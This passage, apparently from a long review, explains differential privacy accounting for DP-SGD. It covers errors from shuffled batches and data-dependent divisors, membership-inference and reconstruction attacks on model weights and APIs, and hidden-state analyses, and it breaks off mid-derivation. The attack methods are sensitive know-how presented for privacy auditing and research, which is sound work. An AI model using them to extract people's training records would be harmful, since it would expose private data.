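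The amount of noise needed also depends on whether the batch size is fixed. With independent sampling, the target adds one gradient to the batch without changing the others. If all batches have the same size, the target replaces another record, and the sum of the gradients can change by 2C instead of C. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer then needs twice as much noise for the same guarantee. With equal noise, some realistic settings give an ε of about 1 with independent sampling and more than 10 with random batches of fixed size. Van Dijk and Nguyen add that the smaller amount is enough only if the adversary does not learn how many records each batch contained.

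### Shuffled batches

A privacy guarantee depends on the procedure that runs, and developers often analyse a different one. Most programs shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and work through them in order, while the analysis often assumes that each record is sampled independently. Independent sampling is slower because it needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size, which modern hardware handles badly. Chua and colleagues trace the mismatch to 2016, when Abadi and colleagues wrote that in practice one shuffles the records for efficiency, but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many developers have since shuffled their records but reported ε as if they had sampled independently.

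Shuffling hides less than it seems to, because the other records can help an adversary work out which batch to examine. Suppose the target has a gradient of +1 and every other record has a gradient of −1. In batches of 100, the gradients add up to −98 in the target's batch and −100 in every other batch. When the target is absent, researchers put a blank record with a gradient of zero in its place to keep the two datasets the same size, and the batch with the blank adds up to −99. Either way, one batch has a different sum from all the others. With independent sampling, the adversary learns nothing from the other records about where the target is.

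For the same 10,000 steps and σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling gives an ε above 10.99, which is hardly better than a fixed, known order. At σ = 1.3, ε is still higher with shuffling (above 0.26) than with independent sampling (below 0.031).

Annamalai and colleagues then measured the gap during training. They trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers, in batches of 100. The adversary saw the parameters after every step and could replace some of the gradients with ones it chose. The table shows their lower bounds on ε, with 95% confidence.

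| Gradients the adversary chooses | Claimed ε = 1 | Claimed ε = 2 | Claimed ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's only | Below 1 | Below 2 | Below 4 |
| The target's, and one in each other batch | 3.46 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| All of them | 4.06 | 5.18 | 6.43 |

The weakest adversary never exceeded the claimed value, so the audits found a violation only when the adversary also controlled some of the other gradients. Larger batches reduced the gap. With batches of 1,000 and a claimed ε of 1, the adversary in the middle row reached only 0.96.

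The researchers also simulated 101 combinations of settings from two published papers on private image and language models, letting the adversary choose every gradient. About two-thirds showed a substantial gap between the claimed and measured ε. The largest gap was for a language model with a claimed ε of 3 and a measured ε of 12.73. The simulations used the published noise levels and numbers of steps but did not train the models, so they show what the settings permit against the strongest adversary without establishing that anyone could extract that much from the published models.

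Small programming differences can widen the gap. Some programs split the dataset into batches before shuffling and then shuffle only the batches, which keeps the same records together. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 290 public code files for non-private training, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first. In their audit at a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured ε was 0.09 when the program shuffled first and 1.00 when it batched first.

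Developers can correct the mismatch by changing either the sampling or the reported ε. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the theoretical result to several passes over the data and describes a practical way to sample independently at large scale, using many machines in parallel. A developer who prefers to shuffle can report the ε for a fixed order. This is always safe because shuffling never makes privacy worse, but the reported value will be much larger.

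### Dividing by the number of records

Dividing the noisy sum by a known constant does not affect privacy. Wang, Cui and colleagues objected in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (May 2026) that in many programs the divisor depends on the data. Some programs divide by the expected batch size, which is the sampling rate q times the number of records N, and others by the actual batch size. Adding the target can then change the divisor, and with it the amount of noise in the output.

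If a dataset has four records and its neighbour has five, dividing by 5q instead of 4q makes the noise 20% smaller in every coordinate. A single coordinate gives only a rough estimate of the noise level, but a model has one coordinate for each parameter. From n coordinates, an adversary can estimate the noise level to within about 1/√(2n), which is 7% for 100 coordinates and 0.07% for a million. Clipping does not limit this leak, because the extra record changes the divisor even if its gradient is zero. The leak also grows with the number of parameters, whereas the standard guarantee for a noisy sum does not depend on that number.

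Wang and colleagues derived new privacy guarantees for a single step. They showed that when the step divides by the expected batch size, these guarantees weaken towards no guarantee at all as the number of parameters grows. When every record takes part in every step (q = 1), they prove that the real leakage can exceed the standard guarantee. At lower sampling rates, the proof shows only that their guarantee is weaker than the standard one, so leakage beyond the standard guarantee is possible but not certain.

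The researchers therefore audited the update step of four published methods: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The conditions favoured the adversary: each audit covered a single step, compared four records with five, and used a model with more than 20,000 or more than a million parameters. For three of the methods, the researchers rebuilt the step using an older version of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, because the released code did not divide the way the papers described. The audits confirm that the leak exists but do not measure how much a model trained on a full dataset reveals.

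Researchers disagree about how much the leak matters for large datasets. Three months earlier, Cebere and colleagues had reported that Opacus computes its divisor from the private number of records, and noted that a similar report had gone without a fix for more than two years. On a small dataset, the library calculated an ε of about 1.2, while an audit found about 2.5. They describe the violation as one that affects small datasets and fades as the data grows. But Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size is noticeably weaker than claimed, even with the full 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For DPSUR, which divides by the actual batch size, their bound stays close to the claim.

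A rough calculation supports them. With 60,000 records, adding one more changes the noise level by only 0.0017%. But in a model with 1.5 million parameters, an adversary who knows the other records could use the noise level alone to reach a true-positive rate about one percentage point above the false-positive rate in a single step. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, the standard guarantee limits that gap to at most half a percentage point, because the target record is used in only one step in 200. The excess is tiny, but it adds up over thousands of steps.

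Wang and colleagues also reviewed the Opacus code from version 0.9.0 to 1.5.4. Version 0.13.0 divides by the actual batch size, later versions divide by the expected size, and recent ones also round it down to a whole number. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of when the rounding began.) Rounding usually hides the extra record, because the divisor changes only when the expected size reaches the next whole number. But with q fixed at 1%, going from 60,099 to 60,100 records raises the divisor from 600 to 601 and changes the noise level by 0.17%, a hundred times more than without rounding. Differential privacy has to hold for datasets of this size too, and an adversary who contributes many records might be able to bring the total to such a number.

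The disagreement is about whether the number of records is secret. If it is public and the same for both datasets, the divisor is a constant and causes no problem. Lebeda and colleagues treat the expected batch size as public, and replacing the target with a blank record also keeps the total unchanged. But Abadi and colleagues compare datasets with and without a record, whose sizes differ by one. Van Dijk and Nguyen handle this in the usual way, by assuming that the adversary knows only roughly how many other records there are and that the effect of one more is small enough to ignore. But the adversary of 2016 may have written all the other records and can count them.

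The original algorithm divides by L, the intended batch size. Dividing by a fixed L is harmless, but the sampling rate L/N then changes slightly with the dataset size N, and the standard proof doesn't cover this change either. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask users to state the number of records or, if that number is private, publish a noisy count and include its privacy loss in the total. The developer can then fix both the divisor and the sampling rate before training starts, so the standard guarantee applies again.

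## Seeing the final parameters

An adversary who knows the training procedure learns nothing about individual records without also observing some result of the training. Abadi and colleagues assume that the adversary has the model's parameters. For a finished model, the adversary sees the final value of every parameter but none of the values from earlier training steps.

### What each level of access allows

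| The adversary sees | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Output text or labels | Send inputs, read the answers and estimate probabilities by asking many times |
| Output probabilities | Compute the model's loss on a chosen record from a single query |
| Final parameters | Run the model without limit, read the values inside the network, compute gradients and train the model further |
| Every iterate | Compare the parameters before and after each training step |

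Each level of access includes the ones above it. Language model providers differ in whether they return the log-probability of each token. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, report that many commercial interfaces do, including those for Gemini and Grok. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) reports that many commercial services do not provide this access.

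Even an adversary who sees only text can recover some of this information. The attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates word probabilities by having the model continue the same text many times, whereas an adversary who receives probabilities needs only one pass through the model.

*It's Our Loss* (2024) points out that research on DP-SGD often uses "black-box" in another sense, for an adversary who sees the final model but no earlier iterate. Someone who holds all the final parameters can therefore count as a black-box adversary.

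### Why an adversary might have the parameters

Abadi and colleagues gave the example of a model stored on a phone, and many current language models are small enough to fit on one. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1.3 billion parameters, which take up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Encrypting the file makes it harder for the phone's owner to read, but the phone has to decrypt the parameters to run the model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) raised the same concern about medical devices. If a device contains a model trained on patients' records, an adversary might reconstruct some of those records.

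When a developer publishes the weights, the adversary only has to download them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes models with public weights and secret training data as increasingly common, and names Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. The developers of both also published the base model, meaning the parameters before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset). An adversary can subtract the base parameters from the final ones to isolate the change that the secret data caused.

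Providers who offer only an API keep the parameters on their own servers, where an intruder or an employee could copy them. Even a trillion-parameter model takes up only about two terabytes, according to Morris and colleagues, so it fits on one portable drive. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about a week. Successful thefts are harder to count than open releases because neither thieves nor their victims have much reason to announce them.

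A developer cannot recall published weights once others have copied them, which matters because attacks improve. In January 2026, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested a new attack on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 66.3% of members, while the best earlier attack found 17.5%. An API provider can respond to a stronger attack by hiding the probabilities, limiting queries or withdrawing the model, but a developer who published the weights after testing them against the older attack can do none of this for the copies other people already have.

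### Whether the loss is enough

Whether the parameters reveal more about a record than the model's outputs do has been the subject of a theoretical dispute.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible membership test needs only the model's loss on the target record. Their proof assumes that training produces parameters θ with a probability that depends on the total training loss alone:

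Pr(θ | training records) ∝ exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, x)), summed over the training records x

The number T, called the temperature, sets how random the training is. Now keep the other records fixed and add the target record z. The sum gains one term, ℓ(θ, z), and everything else cancels when one compares the two cases. Seeing θ therefore changes the odds that z is a member by a factor of

exp((τ − ℓ(θ, z)) / T)

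Here τ is roughly the typical loss on z for models trained without z. If τ = 0.9, T = 0.2 and the model's loss on z is 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, which raises a prior of 50% to 88%. Two models with the same loss on z are equally strong evidence, however much their parameters differ. The adversary still has to estimate τ, for example by training similar models. The argument applies only to black-box adversaries who can get the exact loss, not to those who see only generated text.

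Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this conclusion does not hold for stochastic gradient descent. The assumed distribution fits a training method that adds specially designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary training takes a finite number of sizeable steps. Its randomness comes from the choice of batches, and the amount in each direction depends on how steeply the loss curves in that direction. Suri and colleagues showed that, under these conditions, the probability of ending at θ depends not only on the loss but also on the gradient, the curvature and the distance from the nearest minimum. An adversary can compute those last three only with the parameters.

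The refutation is convincing, but the new formula also relies on assumptions and is an approximation. Its derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl near the minimum and that training has settled into a steady state there. It also assumes that removing one record leaves the curvature and the lowest loss unchanged, which is doubtful for an unusual record.

### The inverse-Hessian attack

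The formula leads directly to an attack. It uses the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around θ. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into an estimate of how far the parameters are from the point where that gradient would vanish. Let

v = H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, z) and u = H⁻¹∇L₀(θ)

where L₀ is the summed loss of the other training records, divided by the number n of candidate records. With learning rate η and momentum m (the share of each step that carries over into the next), the membership score is

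ℓ(θ, z)/(1 + m) − (1/η) · (‖v‖²/n + 2u·v)

plus two small corrections. The first term is the loss on the target. The term ‖v‖²/n measures how strongly the target pulls on the parameters, and 2u·v measures whether its pull points the same way as that of the other records.

Training on the other records alone would settle near θ − u, and training with the target included would settle near θ − u − v/n. Together, the two terms in the bracket equal n times the squared distance from θ to the second point minus the squared distance from θ to the first, with n multiplying the whole difference. The bracket is negative when θ is closer to the point that includes the target, which raises the score. Suppose a model has one parameter, which would settle at 0 without the target and at 0.2 with it. A final value of 0.15 then suggests that the target was included.

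The loss enters the score with a plus sign, although members usually have a low loss. Suri and colleagues explain that one can rewrite the score so that it falls as the loss rises. The two corrections come from weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. They are the measures of strength and alignment with an extra factor of H⁻¹, and both are tiny when the penalty is small.

Suri and colleagues compared the attack with LiRA on small networks. LiRA used 127 other models for comparison, while the new attack used none.

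| Training data | LiRA, members found at 1% false positives | Inverse-Hessian attack, same rate | LiRA at 0.1% | Inverse-Hessian attack at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 4.70% | 13.69% | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.98% | 4.06% | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 2.77% | 2.61% | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The gain is large on the shopping records, small on the clothing and absent on the digits. The researchers also tested the terms separately on a smaller set of shopping records. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 1.0% of members using strength alone, 2.6% using alignment alone and 17.6% using both. Adding the loss raised this to 20.0%, and the weight-decay corrections made almost no difference.

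The attack also needs the gradients of all the other training records, so some of its advantage may come from knowing the data. To check this, Suri and colleagues tried an attack that used the same knowledge of the data but only the loss. They compared the attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). The inverse-Hessian attack scored 0.791 and the loss-based one 0.737, which suggests that the parameters help. But LiRA scored 0.767 without the parameters or the extra knowledge of the data. The inverse-Hessian attack is much weaker without the other records, and Suri and colleagues present it as a tool for auditors rather than a better attack for adversaries.

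Scale is another obstacle. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries. A method that avoids building the Hessian kept almost all of the attack's power on the small networks, but still took considerable time for each record.

### Reconstructing records from weights

Membership inference starts from a record that the adversary already has. Haim and colleagues started from the parameters alone and recovered training images. They used a result about certain simple networks that sort inputs into two classes. If training continues long after the network classifies every record correctly, the direction of the parameter vector approaches one that satisfies

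θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training record, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), Φ is the network's output, and λᵢ is a nonnegative weight. Only the records closest to the boundary between the classes have positive weights. The attack starts with random images and weights and adjusts both until the sum matches the known θ. Large networks have more parameters than the images have pixels in total, so there are more equations than unknowns.

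Haim and colleagues trained one network on 500 photographs of animals and vehicles and another on 500 handwritten digits, and recovered many recognisable training images from each. The training conditions were unusual, with a million passes over the data and extremely small starting values in the first layer. The follow-up *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) removed the need for small starting values, handled more than two classes and worked on networks trained with 5,000 images. But according to *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025), no attack of this kind had gone beyond a few thousand records and mostly simple networks.

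An adversary also cannot be sure that a reconstructed image is real. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that the equation has infinitely many false solutions. One can replace a training image with two others, shifted from it in opposite directions. Suitable weights leave the sum unchanged as long as both images activate the same neurons as the original and fall into the same class. In two-layer networks whose training data leaves some directions of the input space unused, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) also notes that the equation need not identify the true records, particularly when the adversary knows little about the data.

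In practice, adversaries usually know something about the training data. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows the range of possible pixel values, which rules out many false solutions. Refael and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as the adversary knew less. They also found that longer training made networks less vulnerable, even though it brings the parameters closer to satisfying the equation.

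Golbari and colleagues used the same equation for membership inference, which is an easier problem. Their adversary has a large pool of candidate images that includes the training set, so only the weights λᵢ are unknown. Images with large weights are probably members. The table shows the share of members that this attack and LiRA each found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, for classifiers trained on CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs.

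| What the adversary knows | LiRA | Attack on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, source of the images and share of members | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| None of these | 2.27% | 5.32% |

The attack on the weights did better than LiRA only when the adversary could not train realistic copies of the model. (Its apparent improvement in the second row may come from the larger pool of candidates.) So the parameters can partly make up for not knowing the training procedure. An adversary who knows the procedure, like the one Abadi and colleagues assume, gains less from this attack.

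### Reading the weights of language models

Language models are much larger, and their training data consists of words, which an attack cannot adjust gradually as it can pixels. Morris and colleagues therefore selected existing text instead of reconstructing the training data. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and searched public text for passages whose gradients add up to a change in the same direction. In one test, the fine-tuned model was a version of GPT-2 that sorted news articles into four topics. A new model trained on the selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data.

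This recovers what the model learned from the data, but hardly any of the data itself. The selected passages came from Wikipedia, and their vocabulary overlap with the real articles rose only from 82% to 85%. *WARP* (2026) similarly uses a fine-tuned model's weights to estimate how much of its training data came from each subject area. Such results matter to a company that wants to keep its data sources secret, but they reveal little about any individual record.

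Ranjan and colleagues attacked individual records with a method that takes one training step to raise the model's loss on the target record, then measures how much the values inside the network change. A simple classifier combines these changes with measurements from before the step. Across three models and three question-and-answer datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for the best method based on output probabilities.

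These figures probably overstate the gain. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the members to induce strong memorization. The non-members were questions about events after the models' original training or questions paired with false answers, so the attack may partly detect recent or false statements. The step itself also added little, since AUC on Llama 3.2 fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 when they left out everything measured after it. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a related attack from 2025, memTrace, which uses hidden states and attention patterns to infer membership.

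Attacks without access to the parameters have also become strong. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned records into multiple-choice questions and, using only the models' answers, reached an average AUC of 0.873 on six language models. Lu and colleagues used log-probabilities and scored 0.942 on a set of medical conversations. The text-only attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) matched or beat attacks that the paper calls white-box, although some of those may need only output probabilities. The tests differ, so these results can't be used to rank the attacks, but they don't show a consistent advantage for reading the weights.

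How a developer fine-tunes a model can matter much more. Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's parameters. On the same texts, they identified only 1.5% with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Their attack needs only output probabilities from the fine-tuned model, which it compares with the base model's. A published base model can therefore help an adversary attack a fine-tuned version that is available only through an API.

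For models trained with DP-SGD, a test that uses the final parameters can detect less leakage than one that uses the loss. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) audited image classifiers in two ways. In one audit, the adversary inserted a chosen gradient during training and looked for its direction in the final parameters. In the other, the adversary inserted an image and measured the model's loss on it. The second audit detected more leakage when the other training records were ordinary photographs. This shows that access to the parameters does not guarantee a stronger attack, although the audits also differed in what the adversary inserted.

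### One bound for API users and downloaders

A developer who uses the standard analysis of DP-SGD reports the same ε whether people download the model or only query it. The analysis covers an adversary who sees every iterate, and by post-processing its guarantee also holds for the final parameters and an API's answers. However, it does not lower ε to account for what an API user cannot see. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, note that query-only access may rule out many attacks, so the true privacy loss can be lower than the reported ε.

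No smaller bound can hold for every model and every API, because an attacker can sometimes recover all the parameters from queries. For example, logistic regression, a simple classifier, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. If the model has 600 inputs and the API returns exact probabilities, 601 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for every parameter. A smaller bound needs an additional assumption, such as a limit on queries, noise in the answers or a particular kind of model.

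The problem remains even if we consider only deep networks. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the final model's outputs to audit an image classifier that had been trained from the worst initial parameters they could find. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) recounts that the leakage they measured came close to the standard bound. That bound has to hold even for such initial parameters, so a much smaller bound for API users would have to exclude them.

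*Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (2026) makes such an assumption about models that generate synthetic data, namely that the generator's random input makes its outputs behave approximately like Gaussian noise. Under this assumption, membership becomes harder to detect as the training set grows, and leakage grows less than proportionally as more synthetic data is released. The estimates are meant for auditing finished models and do not change the formal privacy guarantee.

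Steinke and colleagues calculated a smaller ε for anyone who sees only the final model, through an API or as raw weights. Their calculation is exact if the loss is linear in the parameters, which it is not for deep networks. They treat the result as a rough estimate and give artificial examples in which the real leakage is higher.

Cheng and Kim (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, obtained a formal privacy guarantee that covers only a generator's outputs. They studied image generators that start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. They replaced the trained network with a formula that computes each step directly from the training images, and limited how much any one image can affect each step. The random noise in each step then provides differential privacy for the generated images. The guarantee does not cover the generator itself, which needs the training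 images to run, so anyone who obtained a working copy would also have those images.

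## Seeing every step of training

An adversary who sees every iterate can study each training step separately. Subtracting each iterate from the previous one and dividing by the known learning rate gives the noisy gradient sum for that step. An adversary who has only the final parameters, such as someone who downloads a finished model, sees the combined effect of all the steps. This is called the hidden-state setting. The standard ε is the same for both adversaries, so researchers have tried to work out how much extra protection hiding the earlier iterates provides.

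### Why the proof covers every iterate

The standard proof bounds the privacy loss of each step, taking the earlier iterates as known, and then adds up the losses. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that composition theorems assume all the intermediate outputs are public, even if the procedure never releases them. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) notes that analysing the whole sequence also covers the final model, because that model is obtained by post-processing the noisy gradients.

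Analysing the final iterate directly is much harder. The gradients at each step depend on the parameters, which depend on the noise from earlier steps, so the noise passes through a long chain of nonlinear updates. Random batches add another difficulty because they make the distribution of the final parameters a mixture with one component for each possible sequence of batches, and the number of components grows exponentially with the number of passes over the data (Ye and Shokri, 2022, *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*). The analysis therefore came to assume visible iterates to make the proof tractable, not because anyone expected most attackers to have them.

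### Who sees the iterates

Some attackers do see the intermediate parameters. In federated learning, a dishonest participant who joins two rounds in a row can subtract one set of parameters from the other to isolate what the group contributed in between. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rules out this kind of sharing because it depends on keeping intermediate results secret. The server is in an even stronger position because it may receive each participant's update separately, and noise that it adds later does not protect anyone from the server itself.

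Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. The research group EleutherAI released 154 of them for each language model in its Pythia collection, which it trained without differential privacy. Most are 1,000 steps apart, so they show only the combined effect of each 1,000 steps. Someone who downloads them all knows more than an adversary in the hidden-state setting but much less than the adversary assumed in the standard proof.

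For most other models, the adversary sees only the end of training. Steinke and colleagues note that training typically happens in closed environments. According to Modi and colleagues, a developer can ensure this by computing the gradients itself and not publishing checkpoints. The developer would also have to protect the checkpoints it saves for crash recovery, since an intruder could take those too.

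### How later noise hides an earlier step

If two training runs use the same records, except that one also uses the target in the first step, the target shifts that run's parameters by a distance d. Both runs add fresh noise at every step. An adversary who sees the first iterate has to distinguish the shift from one step's noise, while an adversary who sees only the final iterate has to detect what remains of the shift beneath the noise of the whole run.

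Feldman and colleagues proved that the later noise does help, as long as the updates never push the two runs further apart. They call such updates contractive. Their proof measures privacy loss by Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which one can convert into an ε and δ. It has an adjustable order α, and for Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, hiding a distance d costs αd²/(2s²). The cost depends on the square of the distance, so it is cheaper to hide the distance in small pieces. If each of k steps hides a piece of length d/k, the total cost is

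k · α(d/k)²/(2s²) = αd²/(2ks²)

Spreading the shift over 100 steps therefore causes a hundredth of the privacy loss of hiding it in one step. This effect is called privacy amplification by iteration.

In a single pass over n records, with one record per step, the record used at step t is hidden by the noise from n − t + 1 steps, including its own. The last record gets no benefit because no steps follow it. The first record's Rényi loss is 1/n of the last record's, so for small losses its ε is roughly 1/√n as large. The order of the records does not have to be random or secret, unlike in the usual analysis of sampled batches. Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing the training on public data so that even the last private records have many noisy steps after them.

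The updates are contractive if the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is not too large. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl or a slope, with no separate valleys, and a smooth loss has a gradient that changes gradually. With the loss θ²/2 and a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves θ, so two runs at 0 and 1 move to 0 and 0.5. On a hilltop, with the loss −θ²/2, the same two runs move to 0 and 1.5. The loss of a deep network has many hills and ridges. Two runs that start close together on opposite sides of a ridge can end up in different valleys, so later steps can enlarge a small shift instead of hiding it.

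### When the privacy loss levels off

Most training passes over the data many times and uses the target record in each pass. Under composition, the total Rényi privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of passes. Ye and Shokri found a different pattern for loss functions that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a certain amount everywhere. Each step that uses the target adds a fixed amount to the privacy loss, while each step that doesn't use it reduces the accumulated privacy loss by a fraction.

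Suppose each pass adds 1 to the privacy loss and the other steps in the pass halve whatever loss was there before. The total after successive passes is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2, whereas composition would give 10 after ten passes. Ye and Shokri proved that the privacy loss approaches its limit exponentially fast, both for shuffled batches and for batches drawn afresh at each step. Their analysis improves most on the standard one for long training runs, and makes little difference if a model needs only a few passes.

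Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that ordinary convexity is enough if the parameters stay within a region of limited size. After each step, the program moves any parameters that have left the region back to its edge. Let D be the greatest distance across the region, L the greatest length of a gradient, n the number of records and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. Up to a constant factor, the Rényi loss after T steps is at most

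(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)}

At first the loss grows with T, as in the standard analysis. It stops growing after about Dn/(Lη) steps, because two runs can never be more than D apart. The proof therefore counts only the leakage from the last Dn/(Lη) steps and adds the privacy loss that remains when the noise in those steps hides a gap of at most D. Altschuler and Talwar also found examples that leak this much, so for a wide range of settings the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

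The levelling off can come very late. With 10,000 records, a learning rate of 0.1, and D and L both equal to 1, the formula gives 100,000 steps. With batches of 100, that is 1,000 passes over the data, far more than most training runs use. Strong convexity lowers the threshold to about 1/(η × the minimum curvature), times a logarithmic factor. With a minimum curvature of 1, the threshold in this example would be closer to a hundred steps.

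### A record used at every step

Hiding the earlier iterates can also add no privacy, even with a convex loss. Suppose the loss is linear in the parameters, so each record's gradient is the same at every step. Every record takes part in every step, the clipping limit is 1, and the target's gradient has length 1. Training runs for T = 100 steps with noise of standard deviation σ = 10.

The final parameters reflect the sum of all the noisy gradients. The adversary can subtract what the other records contributed and undo the learning rate. What remains is a signal of 100 if the target was present, since it added 1 at each step. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of √100 × 10 = 100, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of terms. The signal-to-noise ratio is

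T / (σ√T) = √T/σ = 1

An adversary who sees every iterate has 100 separate observations, each with a signal of 1 and noise of 10. The best way to combine them is to add them up, which again gives a signal of 100 and noise of 100. The final parameters already contain this sum, so both adversaries have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and can find about 9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

This is consistent with the results on levelling off. With a linear loss and no boundary, nothing pulls the two runs back together, so the target moves them further apart at every step. If the target took part only in the first step, the ratio would be 1/10 for the adversary with every iterate and 1/100 for the adversary with only the final parameters. Hiding the iterates helps when some of the noise comes from steps that did not use the target.

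Steinke and colleagues show that linear losses are also the worst case when every record takes part in every step. For any loss, an adversary who sees all the iterates can achieve a ratio of at most √T/σ, and with a linear loss the final parameters alone are enough to reach it. A better bound for this kind of training would have to exclude linear losses or constrain the parameters.

### The last-iterate heuristic

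Random batches change the calculation, because the target then misses most of the steps. The smaller ε that Steinke and colleagues calculated for the final model covers this case. If the loss is linear and each record enters a batch with probability q, the adversary has to distinguish between two distributions:

- without the target, Gaussian noise with variance Tσ²
- with the target, the same noise plus K, where K is the number of steps that used the target and follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability q.

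In the earlier run of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5, where each record took part once on average, the standard analysis put ε just below 1.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶. An adversary with all the iterates can look for a step in which the noisy sum is unusually high. In the step that used the target, the signal is twice the standard deviation of the noise. The final parameters contain only the total, to which the target typically contributes 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.5 = 50. If the loss were linear, ε would be below 0.1 for an adversary who saw only the final model.

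Steinke and colleagues apply this result to deep networks as a heuristic. They justify this by observing that the strongest known attacks insert gradients that stay the same throughout training, as a record's gradient does under a linear loss. They compared the heuristic with the standard ε and with audits of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and of the language model Gemma 2, fine-tuned on a collection of conversations.

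| Model and batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Lower bound from audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier, 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier, 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches made the standard ε much larger, but hardly changed the heuristic, the audit results or the quality of the models. Developers often use very large batches to get a lower standard ε, and Steinke and colleagues suggest that this may be unnecessary. The audits do not prove that it is, since each one measures only what a particular attack can detect. The heuristic does not guarantee privacy either, and a developer who relied on it would be assuming that nobody will find an attack that exploits the network's nonlinearity.

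Steinke and colleagues looked for cases where the heuristic fails, and some of the failures they found are small. When they added a penalty on large parameters to a linear loss, with three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the real ε was 2.274 and the heuristic gave 2.222. The penalty shrinks the older noise and the older signal by the same factor at each step, which can slightly favour the adversary. Across a range of settings, the real ε exceeded the highest heuristic value for any number of steps up to T by at most 3%.

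Other failures are complete. In one example, an artificial penalty moves each parameter's value into the next position after every step and multiplies it by a large constant. The final parameters then contain a separate entry for each step, and the multiplied values are much larger than the noise added later. Another example needs no penalty and instead uses an artificial model in which the other training records' gradients cancel recent noise, detect whether the target took part in the previous step, and store the result in the parameters as a large number. In an audit, this model's final parameters leaked as much as the standard analysis allows. Steinke and colleagues consider both examples highly artificial, but the second is relevant to an adversary who controls the other records, because those records preserve the evidence of the target's participation.

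### A loss function that stores the history

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai independently built a counterexample that needs only one parameter. Its loss function makes training carry out the best possible membership test and store the result in that parameter.

The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed outputs are with the target than without it. When all the iterates are visible, the best adversary calculates this ratio for each step, takes its logarithm and adds up the results. If the noisy sum at a step is v, the logarithm is

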